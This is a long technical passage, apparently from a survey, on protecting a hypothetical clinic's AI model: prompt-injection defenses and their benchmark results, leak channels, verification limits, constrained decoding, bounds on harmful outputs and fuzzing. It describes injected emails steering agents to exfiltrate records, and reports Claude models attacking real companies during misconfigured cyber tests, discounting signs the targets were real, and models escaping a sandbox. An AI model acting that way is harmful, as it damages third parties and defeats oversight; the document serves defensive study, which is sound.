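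Suppose a receptionist asks the clinic's assistant to summarise the morning's email for Dr Lin. In one message, a stranger tells the assistant to forward a patient's record to an outside address. Planting instructions in data that a model will read is called prompt injection. If the model obeys, the label on its working context changes as follows.

| Step | Source of the context | Who may read it |
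|---|---|---|
| The receptionist makes the request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The assistant reads the inbox | Untrusted | Clinic staff |
| It opens the patient's record, as the stranger asked | Untrusted | The patient's care team |
| It asks to email the record to the stranger | Untrusted | The patient's care team |

FIDES can apply two rules at the last step. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the context is trusted, and data may be sent only to people on that data's list of readers. The email breaks both rules, so the software blocks it. The wording of the stranger's message makes no difference, because the software does not have to detect that the message is an attack.

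The first rule also blocks the summary for Dr Lin, because the assistant reads untrusted mail before sending the summary. FIDES avoids this by hiding the emails from the model that plans the work, which receives only a variable name. The planning model calls a second, isolated model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable's contents. It then sends the result to Dr Lin without reading it, so its context stays trusted. The stranger might still spoil the summary, perhaps by making it empty, but cannot choose where it goes.

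The first rule stops outsiders from steering the assistant, but it doesn't stop the model from sending a record to the wrong address by mistake. The clinic wants no leaks from any cause, so it has to enforce the readers rule even when every input is trusted. Kim and colleagues' standard settings let confidential data leave if the context is trusted. They note that removing this exception would also catch the model's own mistakes, but would lead to more approval requests or fewer completed tasks.

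### CaMeL and FIDES on benchmarks

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that separates planning from reading more completely. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model without tools extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and applies a policy before every tool call. For Dr Lin's summary, the program would read the inbox, have the quarantined model summarise it and send the result. The program reads the malicious email after the plan is fixed, so the email can change only the text of the summary.

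Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with 36 attacks planted in the data. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Costa and colleagues reported the following results for FIDES and a basic agent, both using GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored wrongly or that did no harm. The other columns give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

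| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks are the reason no attacks succeeded. Without them, FIDES let 21 through. The hidden variables instead help FIDES complete more tasks, and a better model uses them more effectively. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

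The zeros also depend on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A clinic couldn't label its data this way, because it has no list of future attacks. Many of the attacks are also easy to stop. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of 144 pairs of banking task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. Fixing the plan in advance generally stops these attacks before any policy applies.

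The tasks that both systems fail are those where the right action depends on what an untrusted document contains. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocks most of the actions the file calls for. In the clinic, the equivalent request is "deal with whatever this referral letter asks for". When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies on, it resisted every attack in the completed runs but finished only 18 of 48 task runs (37.5%), about half as many as with the policies off.

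Planning everything in advance gets harder as tasks get longer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (January 2026), which adapts this approach to agents that operate a computer, needed plans averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

Plans of that size have to anticipate many possible screens. On AgentDyn, another benchmark, CaMeL completed no tasks. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) suggests this is because CaMeL cannot handle tasks that continue for several turns after the first request.

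CaMeL's tracking also had gaps, including one that Garby and colleagues found in how it handles conditions. Suppose a plan sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a patient's test was negative. CaMeL marks the flag as confidential only when the change happens. If the test was positive, the flag keeps its public label, and its value reveals the result. Another gap was in an ordinary loop, outside the tracked program, that retried failed plans. Whether the policy blocked an attempt could reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal the rest.

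### Successors from 2026

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on the language for which they had proved noninterference. The theorems describe the actual interpreter that calls the model. Randori completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Its explicit "endorse" command declares untrusted data trusted, and the guarantee against outside influence does not cover data that a plan endorses. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels cannot distinguish the right instructions from the attacker's here, because both would arrive in the same file.

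*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which uses the type system of the programming language Scala to check information flow. The paper reports that TACIT completed roughly as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and blocked every attack except one, in which the agent quoted a hotel review that its policy allowed it to quote.

Other work tries to recover lost tasks. Labels only become more restrictive as an agent reads more, so a long session can leave the agent unable to do anything. *APPA* (2026) replaces the usual abrupt stop with recovery steps that the policy permits. The choice of policy also affects how many tasks an agent completes. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent completed 33.2% of AgentDojo tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under a policy based on where each piece of data came from.

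Kim and colleagues' system, FLOWSH, extends information-flow control to the command line, where nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. It tracks which files and network addresses a command uses and combines their labels. It holds back changes to files until the command ends, and checks each network request before it is sent. With nobody to approve exceptions, FLOWSH blocked all 40 attacks and completed 59% of the office task runs.

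FLOWSH completed every run whose inputs were all trusted or all public, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted and confidential data. Much of the clinic assistant's work falls into the second group, because it reads strangers' emails and patients' records. When an approver was available, FLOWSH completed 21 of those 27 runs, with about 2.5 approval requests per completed run.

### Where the guarantees stop

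A monitor can enforce only the rules it is given, and it relies on labels that may be wrong. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. *SPA* (2026) notes that detailed policies for individual tools can express more than simple labels, but make security depend on each policy being correct and complete. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), 18 attacks succeeded on AgentDojo despite enforcement, four of them because the policy did not list a dangerous combination of tools. Shivakumar and colleagues state that their verified monitor cannot enforce a missing rule.

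An agent can leak secrets through channels it is permitted to use. Singh and Srinivasa studied a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service, while a planted instruction told it to include a secret. A sandbox without network access prevented any harm but also stopped the legitimate uploads. A separate program that delivered requests to approved addresses let through both the reports and the secrets, because it checked the destination but not the contents. A filter for known secret text helped but missed some altered forms. In a small follow-up test, a rule that fixed the exact contents blocked both attacks, but it also blocked two harmless reports that were formatted differently. Converting reports to a standard format before the check let the harmless ones through and still blocked the attacks.

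The clinic's outside mail should use a fixed template, and an ordinary program should fill in the date and time from the appointment system, since a free-text field would give the model somewhere to put a diagnosis. Requests that only read data need the same care. Kim and colleagues check every web request for leaks, because the address itself can carry information to the server.

Some leaks don't involve the contents of messages. Costa and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover timing or the length of network packets. If the assistant takes longer to answer questions about people who are patients, a stranger who times the replies may be able to tell who they are. *Causality Laundering* shows that refusals can also leak information when the monitor's decision to block a request depends on a secret. The clinic can reduce both risks by giving outsiders the same refusal after the same delay, though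 this makes the assistant slower for everyone.

Human approval is also a weak point. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding tool, Claude Code, and pay less attention as requests accumulate. In their tests of approval, they assume an ideal approver who refuses every request that an attack has influenced and accepts all others. They have not tested whether the information FLOWSH displays helps real people decide. If a tenth of the clinic's planned 10,000 daily sessions resembled the tasks that mixed untrusted and confidential data, staff would face roughly 2,500 requests a day.

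Finally, permitted actions can do harm. An approved command that deletes old reports may run on the wrong day, and a summary sent to the right doctor may omit an urgent symptom. Neither breaks any of the clinic's three prohibitions, so a proof that the prohibitions hold does not rule out either error.

### A barrier that was not there

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models could reach the internet during cybersecurity tests it had believed were isolated. The tests required the model to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner had left the internet open.

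Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

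Anthropic first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it added a fourth incident and concluded that the models had also been reckless and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

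Both findings are relevant to the clinic. The premise "this machine cannot reach the internet" was false, and the model did not make up for it. The models' behaviour would also have been a poor way to check the premise. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, so someone who read a few hundred transcripts would probably have seen nothing wrong. A short script that tries to contact an outside server from inside the test machine would have found the open connection at once. Anthropic lists careful checks of every internet path before testing began among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

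An existing barrier can still have a flaw. Earlier in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability. The environment would have passed a connection test, because there was no way out until the models exploited the vulnerability.

### How far formal verification reaches

These cases illustrate the main objection to relying on proofs for AI safety: a proof covers a mathematical model of the world, not the world itself. The clinic can prove that its gateway sends mail only to approved addresses, but the proof does not cover a receptionist who photographs the screen or a technician who connects the server to a second network. Broader claims are harder to prove because nobody has a mathematical description of "harm to patients". Critics add that even chip designers formally verify only parts of a design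 and test the rest, although their circuits are built to behave like simple logic.

Defenders of formal methods reply that many useful claims are much narrower. An example is "This program never approves a command outside this list", which concerns a small piece of software whose behaviour engineers can describe exactly. A proof of such a claim also covers any input that the tests missed and an attacker might find.

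How closely the proof matches the running software varies between systems. Cedar's designers proved properties of a model written in Lean, but people use a version written in Rust, so someone has to check separately that the two agree. Fuzzing, covered in a later section, is one way to look for differences. Shivakumar and colleagues run the verified Lean code, but still have to trust the Python code that passes calls to it, the Lean compiler, and the tools' descriptions of their own effects. Garby and colleagues verified the interpreter that calls the model, but their theorems assume that all data sources are inside the program, which is not true of a clinic's mailbox.

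The objection therefore refutes any claim to have proved that the clinic's records are safe, but it does not refute the narrow claims. A proof about the command checker holds however the language model behaves, provided that its premises about files, permissions and network connections are true. Engineers can inspect and test each premise directly, and they need to do so again whenever somebody changes the configuration.

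## Limiting and bounding what the model can say

For the clinic's ban on drug doses, engineers who run the model on their own machines can change the program that draws each token so that certain text never appears. They can also use the model's probabilities to calculate how likely a forbidden reply is.

### Constrained decoding

In constrained decoding, a program intervenes between the model's calculation and the random draw. The model gives every token v a score ℓ(v), and the software normally makes each token's probability proportional to e^ℓ(v). The program works out the set A of tokens that may come next, given the text so far, and sets every other token's score to minus infinity. The probabilities become

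q(v) = e^ℓ(v) / (sum of e^ℓ(w) over all w in A) if v is in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise.

Engineers call this step masking. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) contrasts it with instructions and further training, which change a token's probability but do not remove the token. A model that has learned to avoid a word may still produce it once in a billion replies, but it cannot produce a masked token.

The rule is often a grammar, a formal description of permitted text, such as the layout of an appointment record. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that if the text after every step is the beginning of some permitted text, then any finished output is permitted. The proof doesn't guarantee that the output will finish, and a length limit may cut a record off halfway. Speed is now less of an obstacle. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports computing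 masks for programming languages up to 700 times faster than earlier methods, and generating output almost as fast as an unconstrained model.

### Why banning words does not ban doses

Suppose the clinic bans the text "500 mg". Masking a single token such as "500" would not be enough, because the model could write "5" and then "00". *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that the number of token sequences that produce the same text grows exponentially with the text's length. In training, a model normally sees each text split into tokens in only one standard way, but *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that the model still gives the other splits some probability.

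The program therefore has to check characters instead of tokens. Before each draw, it adds each candidate token to the text so far and masks the candidate if the result contains "500 mg". Grammars need similar care. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes how a token may cover several of a grammar's symbols or only a fragment of one. Engineers should also convert look-alike characters, such as full-width digits, to a standard form. If they get all this right, "500 mg" cannot appear, regardless of what the patient writes or how large the model is.

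But the model can still write "half a gram", "five hundred milligrams" or "quinientos miligramos". *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions* (Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues, 2018) found 832 ways of writing "Take 1 tablet by mouth once daily" in 25,000 American prescriptions. One was "1 (one) Tablet, Oral, QD". Another prescription, for a twice-daily tablet, was in Spanish. *Use of text-mining methods to improve efficiency* counted 4,964,083 distinct dose instructions in about 457 million Scottish prescriptions from 2009 to 2015. About 58% of them occurred only once, so even a list this long would probably miss many future wordings. A single model may vary its wording less than thousands of prescribers do, but a patient can ask it to use another language or a code.

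*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 194 Italian cards from the game Taboo, in which players describe a word without using certain related words. The experiment shows how a model can still convey a meaning when some words are banned. With instructions alone, Google's Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 91.2% of cards. Masking the forbidden words and their related forms in advance raised this to 98.5%. In nearly all the remaining failures, the model used the target word itself, which was not masked.

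The researchers then asked a model to guess the target from each description. The target was among the model's ten most likely guesses for 17.0% of descriptions when a program removed forbidden words during writing, compared with 11.3% under instructions alone. A few descriptions that gave away the target may explain part of the difference. Even so, the clinic would need the ban to stop descriptions from conveying the target, and it did not.

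A mask can even make a paraphrase more common. Suppose the model begins 90% of its replies about a painkiller with "Take" and the other 10% with "Ask your pharmacist". After "Take", it writes a digit 99% of the time and "a couple" 1% of the time. Without a mask, "Take a couple" appears in 0.9% of replies. If the clinic masks digits, every reply that begins with "Take" must continue with "a couple", so the phrase appears in 90% of replies.

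This happens because the mask acts only after the model has started a sentence that leads to a dose. If the software instead discarded any finished reply with a digit and drew a new one, "Take a couple" would appear in about 8% of the replies it kept. *Attention Meets Reachability* makes the general point that masking does not reproduce the model's own distribution over permitted texts. Results from the unmasked model may not carry over, so the clinic should measure how often the model gives a dose with the mask on.

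### The tree of continuations

Because the model calculates a probability for every token, engineers can learn about replies that they never draw. They can picture all possible replies to one prompt as a tree. The prompt is the root, and each branch adds a token. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the token probabilities along its path:

Pr(reply | prompt) = Pr(token 1 | prompt) × Pr(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

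The model gives one reply at a time, so different replies are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add. Suppose engineers have found three replies that state a dose, with probabilities of 0.2%, 0.05% and 0.01%. The model then has at least a 0.26% chance of stating a dose in answer to this prompt, and unexplored branches can only increase the total. This is a sound lower bound, meaning that it does not depend on sampling luck, but it assumes that the three replies really are violations.

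Calculating the probability that a model will produce one exact passage takes little compute, because one forward pass (a single run of the model over a text) gives the probability of each token. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculated that Llama 1 13B, given the preceding text, would reproduce a passage from *The Great Gatsby* word for word 14.3% of the time. Also counting two near-copies raised the probability to 35.8%. A 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens, which is too many to check. Cooper and colleagues therefore follow only the 20 or so most probable partial continuations at each step. This gives a lower bound on the total probability of the passage and its near-copies, and takes about as much compute as drawing 20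 samples.

When the forbidden event depends on meaning, a judge has to assess the branches. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) built trees for 100 harmful requests, keeping only the more probable tokens at each step. Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters refused every request when the software always chose the most probable token, so a test using only those replies would have given all four a perfect score. Yet harmful branches accounted for between 0.4% and 21.1% of the probability, depending on the model.

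### Searching for rare harmful branches

Following the most probable tokens works poorly when harmful replies are extremely rare. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) guide the search with the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to a prompt and average the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with harmful replies.

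The search repeatedly expands the branch with the highest score. A branch scores higher if it is more probable and if its activations point more closely in the harmful direction. When a branch contains a violation, the search adds its probability to the total and stops expanding it. It can stop there because Nazeri and colleagues treat harm as a safety property, which means no later text can undo it. If the direction is misleading, the total is smaller but still a sound lower bound on the probability of a violation.

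The tests covered four requests, with a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens for each setting. For three of the requests, a reply counted as harmful if it contained a term from a short list. Random sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies, so its lower bound was always zero. The table shows the highest lower bound for each request and, at the same settings, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound from random sampling, which a later section explains.

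| Model | Request | Lower bound from the search | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | Ingredients of an explosive | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Ingredients of an explosive | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Software for breaking into Wi-Fi | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | How to rob a bank | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10% |

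The search also showed how some violations begin. In one experiment, the odd token "IAA" had a low probability but was consistently among the ten most likely tokens, and once the model sampled it, it went on to give the harmful answer. Few testers would have thought to look for that token. The method's term lists are cruder than its search. For example, one Wi-Fi reply counted as harmful warned that hacking is illegal and then named a package for "network-related tasks".

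A positive lower bound proves that a behaviour is present, but a lower bound can't prove that it is absent. At the lowest temperature, where sampling is least random, the search on Phi-4 returned a lower bound of zero. This could mean that the model never gives the harmful answer or that the search covered the wrong branches. Even the positive result for Phi-4 only places the true probability between about 3 in 100 trillion and 28%.

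If the lower bound on the probability of stating a dose is above zero for even one question, that refutes the claim that the clinic's assistant never states a dose. It does not show that the violation rate exceeds the tolerated 3.3 in a million, because the rate also depends on how often patients ask that question.

### Limits on both sides

To get an upper limit as well, engineers have to keep account of every branch that they have not settled. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this by dividing the ends of the explored tree into replies that satisfy a constraint, replies that violate it, and unsettled branches. If V is the total probability of the violating replies and U is that of the unsettled branches, then

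V ≤ probability of a violation ≤ V + U.

The lower limit assumes that all the unsettled branches turn out well, and the upper limit assumes that they all turn out badly.

BEAVER's worked example resembles the clinic's rule on commands. A user asks a model for a command that lists all files, and a violation is any reply containing "rm", "chmod" or the path of the system's password file. The first forward pass gives "ls" a probability of 60%, "echo" 15%, "rm" 12%, "chmod" 5%, "cat" 5% and an empty reply 3%. BEAVER always extends the most probable unsettled branch. After eight forward passes, it confirms three acceptable replies with a total probability of 58% and one forbidden deletion with a probability of 9%. The remaining 33% is unsettled, so the probability of a violation is between 9% and 42%. Counting "rm" and "chmod" as violations as soon as they appear would raise the lower limit to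 17%.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method expanding one branch per forward pass can settle all branches above a given probability in fewer passes. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three constraints, adding instructions meant to provoke violations. The width in the table is the average gap between the two limits, in percentage points.

| A reply violates the constraint if | Maximum length | Average width |
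|---|---|---|
| It contains one of 3,294 email addresses from a leaked collection | 16 tokens | 0.4 to 4.3, depending on the model |
| It completes a program with code that matches a list of insecure patterns | 32 tokens | About 25 for Qwen3-4B |
| A classifier scores any part of it, from the start, as toxic | 32 tokens | 22 to 39, depending on the model |

The limits are tight for email addresses because a few short answers hold most of the probability. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average probability of leaking an address was between 47.7% and 49.0%. The probability of a refusal is harder to bound because a model can phrase one in many ways, each with a tiny probability. This is awkward for the clinic, which hopes to confirm that the model politely refuses to state a dose.

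More computation narrows the gap only slowly. Wadhwa and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on the insecure-code prompts until every unsettled branch had a probability of at most 1 in 100, then 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 10,000. The average width fell from 39 points to 25 and then 15, while the number of forward passes per prompt rose from 219 to 1,161 and then 6,126. If that pattern continued, bringing the width down to the clinic's tolerated rate would take more than twenty further tenfold reductions in the probability limit, each requiring about five times as many forward passes as the one before.

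In these experiments, BEAVER's label "safe" means that the probability of a violation is at most 10%. By that standard, Qwen3-4B was safe on 142 of the 300 toxicity prompts and Llama 3.3 70B on one.

BEAVER is better at proving that prompts are unsafe. On 50 of the toxicity prompts, it proved for 47 that Gemma 3 12B had more than a 10% chance of a violation. Wadhwa and colleagues' own implementation of the method from Nazeri and colleagues proved this for 20. That method gives no upper limit on the chance of a violation, so it could not show that any prompt was safe.

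Each BEAVER interval applies to one prompt, at temperature 1, for replies up to the maximum length. It would not cover a dose in the fortieth token of a reply. Engineers can extend the result to a population of prompts by sampling from it at random, but the conclusion then depends on the sampling and holds only at a stated confidence level.

For models that reason before they answer, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer that followed, so each interval holds for one piece of reasoning. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 80 of the 164 pieces of reasoning that contained acceptable draft code led to answers with more than a 10% chance of being insecure. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line, so a clinic that read only the reasoning would have missed the violation.

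### An upper limit for every prompt

An attacker can choose the prompt, so a limit that holds for one prompt offers little protection. Emde, Paren and colleagues (*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, 2025) obtain limits that hold for every prompt by adding a second, much smaller model. They train this guide model only on text from the intended domain, such as answers to medical questions, and never give it the user's prompt.

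Suppose the main model L answers prompt x with a reply y of N tokens. The guide G calculates how probable y is as a piece of text from the domain. The system, called VALID, releases the reply only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where k sets how strict the rule is. Otherwise it draws another reply, and after T rejections it declines to answer. On any one attempt, the chance of drawing and releasing y cannot exceed the right-hand side, because the system rejects y whenever L(y | x) is larger. Over T attempts, the probability of releasing y is therefore at most

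T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt x does not appear in this limit, so it holds for every prompt, including an attacker's.

For example, suppose the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic reply a probability of one in a thousand, so the whole reply has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. If the rule allows a factor of ten per token, the limit for one attempt is 10²⁰ × 10⁻⁶⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if an attacker finds a prompt that makes the main model almost certain to write this reply, the system will reject it.

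Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions with Llama 3 8B and a guide of 184 million parameters. They also tested it on Shakespeare and on computing news, with Gemma 2 2B and guides of 34 and 109 million parameters. When they set the rule to reject 10% of genuine in-domain answers, 95% of off-topic texts had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three domains.

Stricter limits block more good answers. Without VALID, the medical model scored 73.4% on a standard set of questions. Its score fell to 66.7% when every off-topic test answer had a limit of at most 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% when the maximum was 10⁻¹⁰.

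Each of these limits applies to one exact reply, but a forbidden meaning can be worded in many ways. If each of the nearly five million Scottish dose instructions had a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the limits would add up to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,000. That is about 150 times the rate the clinic tolerates, and it doesn't count the different sentences in which each instruction could appear. The true total might be far lower, but the certificate would not establish that. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable and instead report the largest limit among a finite set of test replies.

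A guide trained on medical text would probably also accept doses, since medical text contains many of them. The clinic could train the guide on replies without doses instead, but a small guide may not distinguish "take it with food" from "take two with food". Emde and colleagues warn that their guides have limited understanding and might not separate similar sentences with opposite meanings.

Another problem is that the guide doesn't process the prompt. If a patient asks how many tablets to take and the assistant answers "Two", the reply states a dose only because of the question, but the guide checks just the word "Two".

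### What each method covers

| Method | Prompts | What counts as forbidden | Result | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | All | Exact text or format | Probability of zero | Any, if engineers control the draw |
| Kapoor and colleagues | One at a time | Meaning, as a model judges it | Lower bound | 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Nazeri and colleagues | One at a time | Mostly listed terms | Lower bound | 3 to 14 billion |
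| BEAVER | One at a time | Anything a fixed program can check in the reply | Lower and upper bounds | 4 to 70 billion |
| VALID | All | Each exact reply separately | Upper bound | 2 to 8 billion, plus a small guide |

The clinic needs an upper limit of a few in a million on the probability that the assistant expresses a forbidden meaning, whatever a patient asks. None of these methods provides such a limit while the assistant can write freely. The judges needed to detect the meaning also make the errors described earlier, so a bound computed with them applies only to how often they flag the meaning, which may differ from how often the assistant expresses it.

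Constrained decoding could provide certainty if the clinic listed permitted replies instead of forbidden phrases. The assistant would choose from, say, 200 messages that a pharmacist had read, and the mask would exclude everything else. The pharmacist would have to consider each message as an answer to any question, because even "Yes" states a dose if the patient has asked "Should I take two?" The assistant could still direct patients to a pharmacist or book a call, but it could no longer explain anything in its own words.

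## Fuzzing and the risk that remains when it finds nothing

If the clinic lets its assistant explain things in its own words, it has to search the output for violations. Engineers can write test cases by hand, but they tend to think of failures they already expect. A fuzzer instead generates and runs large numbers of test cases and checks the results for violations.

If the fuzzer finds no violations, engineers still need to know how likely the next input is to reveal one. Statistical methods can estimate an upper limit on that probability, but they rely on assumptions that often don't hold for language models.

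### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer starts from a few valid inputs, known as seeds, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a seed and mutates it, for example by changing a digit or inserting part of another seed.
2. It runs the system on the result.
3. A detector decides whether the run contained a violation.
4. If the run reached something new, the fuzzer keeps the input as another seed.

Suppose the clinic's engineers fuzz the script that prints monthly reports. The seed is a request for the March 2026 report. One mutation changes the month to 13, and another replaces the date with a file name. The detector checks which files the script opens and which processes it starts.

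The fourth step provides feedback. A blackbox fuzzer omits it and keeps mutating the original seeds, whereas a greybox fuzzer uses it to reach deeper into the program. Feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed when a program makes several checks in a row. Suppose a program accepts a file only if the first four bytes have particular values. A fuzzer that guesses all four at once succeeds about once in 256⁴ attempts, or 4.3 billion. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, a greybox fuzzer can keep each input that passes one more check and then vary the next byte. It needs about 256 attempts per byte, or about 1,000 in all.

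For ordinary software, "something new" usually means code that no earlier input has reached. Engineers can have the program record which branches each input takes, where a branch is one of the ways the code can continue from a given point. Coverage is the share of branches that the tests have reached. This measure works well for the clinic's scripts and for parsers, the programs that read structured data such as dates and attachments.

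Code coverage is almost useless for testing the language model itself. The model performs nearly the same calculations, with different numbers, whether it states a dose or refuses to. A single greeting could execute most of the code that runs the model. Testers of model behaviour therefore need to measure coverage of something else, such as types of user request or sequences of tool calls.

### Fuzzing the tools that a model calls

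*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) fuzzed tools on the assumption that an attacker may control everything the model passes to them. Engineers make the same assumption when they build barriers outside the model. It allowed *ToFu* to test the tools without running an agent. The study covered 3,405 tools on 273 servers, which are programs that offer tools to models through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

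Many of the faults ToFu tests for do not cause a crash. A tool that should read files in only one folder may open a file elsewhere and return normally. ToFu therefore has 74 detectors, each an ordinary program that checks for one kind of fault. A language model reads each tool's description, selects the relevant detectors and writes about 11 seed inputs. The fuzzing then runs without the model, so no model judges the results.

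ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs. Ananto and colleagues reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 reproducible bugs on 118 servers. In 115 of these, a tool returned hostile text without making it safe. Another 64 gave access to files outside the permitted folder, and 58 let hostile text into a log. Only five sent data out and three allowed an operating system command, but these kinds of bug matter most for the clinic's first two prohibitions.

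One minute of fuzzing per tool found 231 of the 253 bugs. Fuzzing 34 of the servers for 24 hours each found the other 22, all between 111 seconds and 70 minutes after fuzzing of the affected tool began.

ToFu's one-minute campaign may have left much to be found, because it ran only about 45 inputs per second, or some 2,700 in a minute, and many tools never reached their main code. In a repeat of the campaign, ToFu executed 1,507 of the 3,405 tools. On one server it executed all 123 tools, but only one returned a success because the rest failed at login.

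Ananto and colleagues also ran five other analysis tools on the same servers. Of the servers that another tool flagged but ToFu did not, about 63% failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before their main code ran. Before relying on a clean result, the clinic should therefore check how many of the fuzzer's inputs its scripts accepted.

Repeating a campaign changes which candidate bugs it finds. Three one-minute campaigns with the same seeds and detectors produced 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. Removing the seeds had a larger effect. The total fell to 244, and candidates involving forbidden file access fell from about 100 to one.

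Switching on all 74 detectors for every tool revealed 13 real bugs that the normal selection had missed, but it more than doubled the number of reports. For the tools that only this setting flagged, over 90% of the reports were false.

ToFu tests one call at a time, so it can miss a bug that appears only when one call creates a file and another reads it. Anyone who repeats such tests should run them in a sandbox, because during this study one server deleted files outside its folder and another started processes without limit.

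### A grid of user behaviours

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) fuzzes the model itself, replacing code coverage with a grid of things users do. It gives models a role and four principles to follow. The roles are a tutor, a financial adviser, a job interviewer, a hostile character in a game, and an agent that does office work on the web.

The grid comes from a classification of user behaviour based on 1,200 real conversations with AI systems. The classification combines four things a user may want (information, processing of information, guidance on a procedure, or new content) with four ways of pursuing them, such as being sociable or trying to steer the conversation. Crossing these 16 combinations with the four principles gives 64 cells. In a grid for the clinic, one cell would cover whether the system keeps to the ban on doses when friendly patients ask how to take their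 tablets.

A planning program picks cells that have had few conversations and describes a user whose goal conflicts with the principle. A language model then plays this user for eight turns. A monitor rejects implausible messages, and a judge scores every reply against all four principles. Over time, the planning program uses these scores to devote more conversations to variations on those that produced violations. The simulated user never receives the scores, so it can't use them to tune its messages in ways that no real user would.

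Ghate and colleagues ran 15 campaigns of 240 conversations, one for each combination of the five roles and three models. All 15 campaigns covered at least 89% of the grid, and 12 covered more than 98%. When they instead asked a model to invent difficult users without the grid, coverage was between 39% and 69%.

A method that fills in a grid will score well on that grid, so they also grouped the violations by similarity of text. With the grid, the same number of conversations produced 26% more kinds of failure. This is better evidence than the grid score that the search was broader.

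The failures were common. As a tutor, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B clearly breached its rule on academic integrity in 83.6% of conversations. As the hostile game character, it ignored the player's safety signals in 58%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to fail in the opposite way, breaking character in 73%. The clinic is looking for violations that may be a hundred thousand times rarer, and a search that finds frequent failures quickly may still miss the rare ones.

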